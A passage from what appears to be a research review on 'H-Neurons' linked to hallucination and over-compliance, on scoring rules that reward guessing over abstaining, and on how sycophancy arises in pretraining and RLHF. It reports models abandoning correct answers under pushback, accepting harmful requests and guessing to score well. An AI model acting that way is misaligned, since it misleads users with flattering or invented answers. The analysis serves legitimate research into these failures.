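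The sycophancy test doesn't cover the Sydney reply either, because the user expresses doubt without naming an answer. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, messages that only express doubt and messages that name an answer act through mostly different attention heads.

Gao and colleagues also describe no comparison with random neurons for the four compliance tests, though they made one when they tested detection. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to H-Neurons.

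### What the selection compares

Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding a tendency to comply, but they did not select these neurons by comparing cases where the model complies with cases where it doesn't. The model answers the questions in both training groups, reliably correctly in one and reliably incorrectly in the other. Under Simhi and colleagues' test, nearly all the false answers would count as errors from ignorance.

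To find neurons for over-compliance, researchers would need to compare false answers with abstentions on questions where the model lacks the relevant fact. Models produce both, as Gemma 2 2B did on unknown names in Che and Li's test. Neurons that were more active in the false answers than in the abstentions would be better candidates for over-compliance neurons, especially if they were equally active on known and unknown names when the model answered.

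The selection procedure can't distinguish neurons that drive compliance from neurons that respond to an obscure subject, a weak memory or an unusual name. Compliance may come in degrees, and answering without knowledge may take a stronger push than answering with it. Neurons that supply the push would then be more active in false answers, but so would neurons that respond to these other features. The case for over-compliance therefore depends almost entirely on the scaling experiments.

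### Other explanations for the scaling results

The simplest alternative is that the neurons respond to low confidence. A model may have several weak candidate answers to a question it always gets wrong, since its ten wrong answers don't have to agree, whereas it has one strong candidate for a question it always gets right. Amplifying a low-confidence signal could make the model give up a correct answer more easily when a user doubts it. It is less clear why this would make the model accept harmful requests.

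The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues collected could test this explanation. If H-Neurons are mostly inactive during those errors, they track uncertainty. If they are as active as during other false answers, low confidence alone does not explain their activity.

The neurons might instead commit the model to giving a substantive reply. Amplifying them would then make the model answer when it should correct a premise or refuse a request, which explains two of the tests well. This is close to what Gao and colleagues propose, except that it doesn't involve the user's wishes. However, we would expect a model that is more committed to its answer to defend it, and amplification generally made models abandon correct answers when challenged.

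Deference to context explains the results of all four tests better. A model that relies more on the prompt and less on its stored knowledge will tend to accept a question's premise, accept a passage's claims, change its answer when a user doubts it, and follow instructions. The same neurons might be active during false answers because the model has little stored knowledge and relies instead on the wording of the question.

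Deference, unlike over-compliance, should help when the prompt is right. The FaithEval result is some evidence of this. The model's instructions are to answer from the passage, and the compliance rate is the benchmark's standard accuracy score, so amplifying the neurons made the models better at the task as written. A clearer test would give a model an accurate passage that contradicts something it has learned wrongly. If amplification then made its answers more accurate, it would be misleading to describe the neurons as favouring compliance over truth.

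Scaling could also just damage the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong amplification may push it outside its normal range of activity, and suggest this as a reason for the irregular curves. The steeper slopes in small models also fit this explanation. But damage doesn't easily explain why suppressing the neurons lowered compliance, since damage should make the model worse whichever way the neurons are scaled, or why accuracy rose on FaithEval, where I would expect a damaged model's answers to be more random.

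A control with random neurons would help settle this only if they came from the same layers as the original neurons and had similar CETT values. Most neurons contribute very little to their layer, so tripling the activity of a random set may do nothing even in a fragile model. Researchers should also check whether tripled activity ever occurs naturally, since Che and Li found that features with large effects at extreme values can have almost none at ordinary ones.

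The H-Neurons may not all represent the same thing. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* traces internal signs of truthfulness to two sources by blocking attention and patching tokens. One depends on information that flows from the question to the answer, and the other is evidence in the generated answer. A classifier that reads answer tokens could draw on both. Some of its neurons might respond to a lack of support from the question and others to an answer that resembles a guess. There is no reason to expect scaling to affect both groups the same way.

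### Evidence for an origin in pre-training

Gao and colleagues next asked whether the neurons appear during next-token training or during later tuning. They applied the classifiers they had trained on the six assistant models to the corresponding base models, without refitting. To get short answers from the base models, they added "Answer:" after each question and stopped the reply at the first line break.

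For all six models, the classifiers ranked false answers higher than true ones much more often than chance on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ. The AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. The activity that distinguishes false answers from true ones therefore exists before a model is trained as an assistant.

They also measured how much tuning changed each neuron. For the weights with which a neuron reads the residual stream, and again for the pattern it writes back, they computed

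change = 1 − cos(weights before tuning, weights after tuning)

They put the two values on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A random group would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so tuning changed them less than it changed most neurons.

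In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, and Gao and colleagues compared the weights for only one of them. Tuning can also change a neuron's role without changing its weights, by altering the layers that feed it or the layers that use its output. The weight comparison is therefore weaker evidence of unchanged function than the transfer of the classifiers.

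Both results concern detection. Gao and colleagues report no scaling experiments on base models, so they have not shown that the effect on compliance exists before tuning. A classifier that detected obscure subjects or low confidence would also transfer to a base model, because the same facts are hard for the base model to recall. Ferrando and colleagues also found their features for unknown names in a base model.

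Gao and colleagues link their result to the theory that next-token training makes some false answers unavoidable. Their result is compatible with the theory, but the theory doesn't depend on a tendency to comply, and it gives no reason to think the same neurons would later make an assistant yield to a user.

### Detection replicates, but localisation does not

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. It applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. In Gemma, four to nine neurons were enough to detect false answers with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on Natural Questions. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on each dataset.

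Cavus and colleagues say that these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison uses two different measures. Their "gap" is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, allows a fairer comparison. It was 71% on TriviaQA, below the 77% that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

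Like Gao and colleagues, they trained a classifier on TriviaQA and tested it on the other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on Natural Questions, so detection replicates reasonably well within factual question answering.

Cavus and colleagues labelled their data differently, though. They counted a reply that declined to answer as incorrect, and they labelled a question "hallucinated" if none of its ten replies was correct. A question the model always declined to answer could therefore be labelled "hallucinated", and they don't report how often this happened. If it happened often, their classifiers detect a lack of knowledge whether or not the model makes something up, which is almost the opposite of detecting over-compliance.

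They also tested whether the selected neurons are special and found that most are not. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions in Gemma, 19 had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of at least one neuron outside the selection.

The penalty used to find H-Neurons can make the choice between neurons with the same activity arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have activity c. A classifier can give one a weight of 2 and the other 0, or give each a weight of 1, and its predictions will be identical because 2c = c + c. The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 2 in both cases, and small chance variations in the data can determine which neuron is selected. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 for the first choice and 2 for the second, so it would keep both neurons.

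When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with squared weights, at most a quarter of the original H-Neurons were among its highest-ranked neurons, and for Natural Questions none were. They also repeated the original selection on random resamples of the data. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both, and it averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. The value for TriviaQA was 0.47, which for two sets of ten neurons would mean that they share about six.

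The selected neurons also differed between question sets. In Gemma, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance among 348,160. TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one, and BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none. Yet classifiers trained on one set also worked on the other two. The selected neurons seem to be interchangeable with many others that carry the same signal.

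Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, show how widespread the signal is. They tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam and research questions. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each separated wrong answers from right ones, then trained classifiers on the top-ranked neurons and on randomly chosen ones.

The best neurons had a clear advantage only in groups smaller than about 50. Random groups caught up at about 300 neurons. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.859 across the four models, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for the main classifier, and the difference was never more than 0.007. H-Neurons therefore capture the signal in a small set, but other neurons carry it too. This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose groups were mostly small enough for selection to help.

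Vankadaru and colleagues measured neuron activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any answer. Their classifier may therefore be detecting how hard the question is for the model, or an answer that is already forming. Both seem more likely than a signal of fabrication itself. They selected neurons by a different method and used multiple-choice questions, so their neurons may not be the H-Neurons. Still, their result supports the suspicion that neurons can predict errors just by reflecting what the model doesn't know.

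### Transfer between domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the signal extends beyond general knowledge. For five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on six domains and tried each classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, only slightly better than chance. AUROC fell by at least 0.16 in every model.

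They conclude that hallucination involves different groups of neurons in different domains. That may be too strong, because several of their tasks don't involve recalling facts. In the financial task, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. In the moral task it judges behaviour, and in the programming task it decides whether code has a security flaw. A model can misjudge the sentiment of a sentence without hallucinating in the usual sense.

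The comparison between general knowledge and school science is more relevant. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.861 on TriviaQA and 0.604 on science, and one trained on science scored 0.802 on science and 0.559 on TriviaQA. These drops are still large, but answer format may explain part of them, because the science questions are multiple-choice and the TriviaQA questions are not. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer from TriviaQA to BioASQ, both of which use free-form answers.

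Some of the transferred classifiers did worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons indicate errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

On tasks with only two answers, a simpler possibility is that the classifier detects which answer the model gave and has learned nothing about hallucination. Suppose a model says "yes" too often when asked about code, so that most of its errors are false yeses. A classifier could then do well by detecting "yes". If the model's errors on moral questions are mostly false noes, the same classifier will tend to rank wrong answers below correct ones. One test is whether the scores still predict errors among replies that give the same answer.

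These results therefore count against a universal detector of wrong outputs, but less clearly against a common signal for missing facts. Such a signal could still appear when a model recalls general, medical and scientific facts, even if it is useless for judging sentiment.

### Do the neurons control false answers?

In the follow-up experiments, Cavus and colleagues also took the step missing from the original argument. They scaled the neurons and counted errors on 500 factual questions, with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The random neurons came from the same layers as the H-Neurons.

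| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the models more accurate or made them abstain more. Accuracy fell in both models. In Gemma it fell by 2.4 points, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4, so only about one point is specific to the H-Neurons. Cavus and colleagues say the effect is statistically significant beyond the random baseline, but their test compares switching off H-Neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons.

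The direction of the effect is hard to interpret because the scoring counts abstentions as wrong. Accuracy would not change if a false answer became "I don't know", which is the improvement that Gao and colleagues' account predicts, but it would fall if a correct answer did. The fall in Gemma's accuracy could therefore mean that the model gave more false answers or that it became more cautious about everything.

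The selected neurons may also differ in kind from the original H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in false answers. Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a nonzero weight, so some of theirs may be more active in correct answers, and switching those off could plausibly do harm. Cavus and colleagues also did not test whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities.

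Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons in three models, using 200 new questions in each domain, and found no effect. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by −0.06 points. If all three models answered the questions in all six domains, 0.19 points is about seven answers out of 3,600. Scaling random neurons had no effect either.

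Most of those questions limit the model to a fixed set of answers. A model that has to choose between "positive" and "negative" can't abstain, so the experiment could hardly have detected a change in willingness to answer. The null result is better evidence about the other part of an error like Brekke's, which is the choice of a particular answer. It suggests that these neurons do not determine that choice when the model has to make one.

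Vankadaru and colleagues also failed to control the models by steering them, across 16 combinations of models and medical question sets. They steered with the neurons that had the highest CETT values, with the direction along which activity varied most, and with the difference between average activity on wrong and right answers. Steering the selected neurons did not work meaningfully better than steering random ones. This is useful evidence because they tried several methods and compared against random neurons, although a medical exam also requires the model to choose an option.

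The signal may be spread too widely for any small group of neurons to matter. If hundreds of neurons carry nearly the same information, switching off nine may have little effect on later layers. Or the model may not use the signal at all. Disabling all the strongly correlated neurons together would help to separate these explanations, as long as the researchers also checked that the model could still do other tasks.

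None of these experiments reproduces a clear effect on the rate of false answers. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and they warn that reducing hallucination this way may make a model less helpful.

### What a test of the shared mechanism would need

None of the three follow-up studies repeats the four over-compliance tests. Vaddi and Vaddi point out that they measured accuracy, whereas Gao and colleagues measured over-compliance, and that the neurons may affect one and not the other. The failure to control factual errors therefore doesn't refute the original results on false premises, misleading passages, pushback and harmful requests. Those results still depend on one group's experiments, with no reported control using random neurons.

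The shared-mechanism claim has weakened more than the compliance results have. It requires the neurons to influence both invented facts and compliance, but attempts to show an influence on invented facts found little or nothing. On present evidence, the same neurons predict false answers and may affect compliance. This could happen if the neurons that track weak knowledge also make the model rely more on the prompt.

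A direct test would ask the same model two kinds of question. The first would be about obscure people like Brekke, with no suggested answer and the option to abstain. The second would be about facts the model reliably knows, such as Australia's capital, with and without a user's false opinion. Researchers would scale the H-Neurons within their ordinary range and count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately.

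They would then repeat the experiment with other neurons from the same layers that have similar CETT values. If suppressing the H-Neurons, but not the others, made the model abstain instead of inventing birth years and also restored the correct answer, Canberra, Gao and colleagues would have strong evidence for a shared cause. If it restored Canberra but the model kept inventing birth years, the neurons would affect only sycophancy. If it made the model abstain on both questions, even when the user offered no opinion about the capital, the neurons would affect its willingness to answer anything.

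## What next-token training and right-or-wrong grading reward

Base models also state falsehoods, although no one has yet trained them to serve users. A theory of these errors could therefore explain invented facts without appealing to over-compliance. Kalai and colleagues' theory is that next-token training makes some false statements unavoidable even if every training text is true, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

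### From writing statements to judging them

In next-token training, a model that gives a passage probability q incurs a loss of −log q. The loss grows without limit as q approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give some probability to any text that might appear. Suppose the model has learned only that an engineer was born in the nineteenth century. Its expected loss is lowest if it spreads its probability evenly over the hundred years. If it then samples a year from that distribution, the year will be wrong 99 times in 100.

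Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model learns from, and half are random picks from a list of plausible falsehoods. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Any language model can take the test by a fixed rule: accept a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, and otherwise reject it. The theorem is then

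share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that real text gives them.

In an invented example, ten engineers each have 100 possible birth years, which makes 10 true statements and 990 false ones. Real text mentions each engineer equally often and always gives the correct birth year, so each true statement has a probability of 0.1. The training text happens to cover only eight of the engineers. A good model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the eight statements it has seen and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly among the 200 possible statements about the other two engineers, giving each 0.001.

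The cut-off is 1/990, or about 0.00101, so the model accepts the eight familiar statements and rejects everything else, including the two true statements it wasn't trained on. Those two make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so the model misclassifies 0.1 of the whole test. The accepted statements have a total probability of 0.8 under both the model and the real text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 10/990, or about 0.19. The model's actual error rate is 0.198, because 198 of the 200 statements about the unfamiliar engineers are false.

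The general proof works the same way. Valid statements below the cut-off make up at most V/E of what the model writes, since each has a probability of 1/E or less. If real text falls below the cut-off a fifth of the time, and the model's output does too, nearly all of that fifth must be false. Each false statement above the cut-off also counts at least double, because it makes up more than 1/E of the model's output but only half of 1/E of the test.

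The bound allows a model to make no errors if δ is large enough. If the model in the example wrote only about the eight familiar engineers, at 0.125 each, it would never state a falsehood. But δ would then be 0.2, and the model would predict text poorly, with an infinite loss on any true sentence about another engineer. A model that always writes "I don't know" also avoids errors at the expense of a large δ.

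Ordinary training keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work reproduces charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. So the theorem applies to base models and doesn't imply that a finished assistant has to invent facts.

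### Facts that appear only once

To predict a base model's error rate, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts it has missed, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

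Their formal version covers questions and allows the training text to contain many abstentions. Let s be the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, W the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and N the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, W is 364. With s = 0.2, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12 and the bound falls to 0.08, so the simple rule that a fifth will be wrong if a fifth are seen once is a good approximation only with a lot of data. A companion result shows that some calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about s, so the estimate is close to exact in this setting.

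The setting is artificial, though. It assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, that the training text contains no errors, and that later questions resemble those in the training text. Errors in the text or several ways to state a fact would probably make the model worse. Connections between facts could make it better. For example, a model that has learned that Brekke finished a bridge in 1910 can rule out most birth years for Brekke, so it will guess the right one more often than it could if the answers were unrelated.

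The singleton bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear often, such as capitals, for which s is near zero. Models have often invented references, even though web pages and reference lists repeat the titles of published books and articles. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the network storing titles less reliably than a database would. The bound doesn't explain failures to recall the facts that Calderon and colleagues found encoded, or errors despite knowledge, either. It therefore explains only errors from ignorance, which the Brekke answer seems to be.

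Nothing in it depends on a user. A program that only ever continued obituaries would be subject to the same bound.

### Why a guess outscores a blank

Later training could teach a model to abstain on the facts it missed, and it partly does. The second part of the argument concerns why this hasn't gone further. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or a blank. The expected scores are

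answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

Answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. If the model gives 1871 a 2% chance of being Brekke's birth year, answering "1871" raises its expected score by 0.02. In the preprint, OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used strict right-or-wrong grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

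A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

Solving t = L/(1 + L) for L gives L = t/(1 − t), the wrong-answer penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. At 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

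Error penalties are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. The researchers concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model also has to estimate the stakes.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models. The accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 fell from 0.49 to 0.36, although its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would have rejected the one that made fewer errors. With an open rubric, the safeguard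 helped every model at every penalty. But at zero penalty, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain, so that result doesn't show that abstaining helps there.

Without any safeguard, stating a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, so the model could withhold many of the answers it normally gives. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question. They guess too much even when the penalty is in the prompt, so the incentive is only part of the problem, and the models also overrate their answers.

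The experiment shows what accuracy scores would favour, but not that such scores made today's models guess. Showing that would require training a model on them.

### Training with a price on errors

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of rewarding answers. Like the other studies below, it draws a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an invented date and "I don't know" both score −1, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only these, while any lucky guess scores higher than an abstention. *TruthRL* reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under this reward. When a correct answer scored +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate.

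This is good evidence for the grading argument because a reward for correctness alone, with no measure of how pleasing a reply is, was enough to train abstention away.

A problem with the three-way reward, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, is that it fixes the threshold for answering at 0.5, since answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. *TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on the model's other attempts at the question. If a share p of them was correct, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which runs from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

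A more serious difficulty is that a model can learn to abstain from everything, even if the scoring rule favours the right behaviour. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. Early in training, such groups can be common enough that the model stops answering before it finds the correct answers it could have given. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) observed this collapse with the fixed three-way reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it mathematically and calls its results "the dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' programme.

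The caveat applies to the remedy, not to the diagnosis that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Collapse isn't inevitable. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 by combining a reward for correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and let r be the stated confidence. With equal weights, the reward is

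c − (r − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence r, the expected reward is p − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r². This is highest when r = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

If the Brier term counted double, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08 on average. The model would get a higher score, zero, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore argues that correctness has to carry more weight than calibration. A model trained this way might still name 1871, but with a confidence of 2%, and the developer could hide any answer whose confidence fell below a chosen level.

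Released models differ widely in how they handle missing knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models about invented entities, events after their training data ended, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Their composite score combines abstaining or hedging, avoiding flat falsehoods, and stating confidence accurately. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find information that was in a document. Models that held back more were not reliably better at stating their confidence, though 14 models is too small a sample to settle this. The spread fits the idea that developers can train restraint separately from ability, but the study doesn't identify what in training caused it.

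### Could training text teach compliance too?

Next-token training might also produce a tendency to comply. On a web page, an answer usually follows a question. People who don't know the answer mostly don't reply, and an obituary writer looks up the date before writing it down. The text doesn't show that the people answering had this knowledge, so a base model that imitates it will answer whether or not it has the fact.

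That habit resembles over-compliance in Gao and colleagues' broad sense, and it could be part of what their H-Neurons detect in base models. But the model would be imitating people who answered because they knew, which it could do without representing anyone's wish for an answer.

A similar argument applies to opinions. Repeating a stated answer is often a good way to continue a page, and replies to an opinion may often endorse it. If this conjecture about training text is right, base models should lean towards an opinion in the prompt, which researchers can measure.

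### Do base models agree with users?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which conflict. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither added to nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues saw the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the opinion tests on them that year.

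Results from 2026 still conflict. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) counted how often a misleading cue in the prompt changed an answer. Four of five base models had only about 0.2–4% as many changes as their tuned versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found nearly the opposite. It used the same prompt format for base and tuned models and compared them on questions that both had answered correctly without a cue. The table gives the share of those answers that the cue changed.

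| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The differences for the smallest Gemma and for OLMo could be chance, but the other four base models clearly gave in to the cue more often. Format may explain some of the disagreement. In a chat format, four of the base models answered only 11–16% of the questions correctly even without a cue, and for three of these the comparison reversed. A base model that rarely produces a usable answer has few correct answers that could change, so a raw count of changes can make it look resistant to the cue.

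Yao and colleagues identify a second reason. An answer changes only if the user's claim moves the model by more than the lead its own answer had. They measure the lead as

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

and call the amount by which a claim reduces the lead its push. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2. Its lead is ln 3, or 1.1. A tuned model at 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer and not the second's, although the claim influenced both equally.

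The measurements covered 13 stages of training across five families of open models, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. That can explain why the base models in the table change more answers without being more deferential.

When a single message contained both the question and a claim, every base model moved towards the claimed answer, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger known to be unreliable. Base and released models agreed on the direction of such differences in 196 of 200 comparisons, but the differences were small in base models. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had nearly as large an effect as the unreliable stranger's claim, and the user's own opinion added only about one more unit of lead. Much of the apparent deference in base models is therefore a response to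 the mention of an answer.

This is the setting of the Sydney example, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that base Llama already has most of the heads that carry an asserted answer. Next-token training seems to create the pull towards Sydney. Tuning then raised the weight of the user's opinion to between two and four units above that of a bare mention in three of the five families, but barely changed it in the Llama models.

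### Giving way in conversation

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. They abandoned at most 20% at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest fifth. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), three base models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions at rates of 59–78%, and all three finished models did so less often than their base versions. This seems incompatible with the earlier result, but the two tests differ in several ways. Yang and colleagues' challenges escalated from simple disagreement to an argument with a citation, so a model might have had a reason to change its answer. The base models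 also wrote free text, much of it malformed. The researchers filtered this text before another model judged what remained.

A base model may also change its answer whatever the user says next, and neither of those differences addresses this. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested for it by giving models a short moral story and a verdict written on the model's behalf, then having the user object, give an opinion or make an irrelevant remark. After its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B reversed the verdict 46% of the time when the remark was irrelevant. Yang and colleagues describe no such control, so part of their 59–78% could come from the same instability.

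Huang and Cai followed 30 model lineages from base model to release. Even after subtracting this instability, they found that models in most lineages yielded to opposing opinions before any tuning as assistants. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised reversals by 24 percentage points at the end of the first training stage. The effect reached 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, which was still next-token training but used text that included instructions and replies. In another lineage, Apertus, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies to requests, and then rose from 10 points to 27.

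This result is limited evidence about known facts because the model did not write the verdict itself. When it drops the verdict, it may be returning to the view it would have given. Yao and colleagues' test is closer to the case of a user who persuades a model that Canberra is the wrong answer, and the base models in that test mostly kept their answers. The timing in OLMo also suggests that "base model" is no longer a clearly defined category. If developers put conversations into the pretraining text, next-token training can teach a model to do whatever the assistants in those conversations do.

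### How much one cause could explain

Right-or-wrong grading does not reward a model for abandoning a probably correct answer to agree with the user. Suppose a user believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a 95% probability to Canberra and 3% to Sydney. Answering Canberra has an expected score of 0.95 and answering Sydney 0.03, whatever the user would prefer. The same reward that encourages a model to invent a birth year should therefore also encourage it to correct this user.

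The two errors could still share this cause when the model is unsure. Suppose its best guess has a 40% chance of being right, and the answers that users suggest in training are right 70% of the time. Agreeing then scores better than guessing alone, so a reward for accuracy would teach the model to defer to users on facts it only half knows. Guo and colleagues worry about these cases. The model might then also defer on some facts it knows better.

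But deference learned in this way should weaken as the model becomes more confident in its own answer, and in single messages it does. The push from "I think the answer is B" varies only moderately with the model's confidence, so the answer changes often when its lead over B is small and rarely when it is large. Yao and colleagues found that confidence mostly stops preventing these changes in conversation. When the user replied with the same sentence after the model had answered correctly, the tuned OLMo 2 models changed all of their most firmly held answers, and the released Mistral and Llama models changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen 2.5's released model kept about three-quarters, so tuning doesn't have to produce this. A reward for accuracy would penalize each of those changes, so something else in the tuning must have taught the models to make them.

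## What preference tuning rewards, and whether the two failures move together

Preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of both failures, because it rewards replies that people like. People may like replies that agree with them, and they may also prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, which could encourage invented facts. But these are two different rewards, and a model could learn from one without the other.

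### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

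P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write replies that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this last step:

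new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Preference tuning can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than correction. If the language model agreed 20% of the time before tuning, it will agree 65% of the time with β = 10 and 93% of the time with β = 20.

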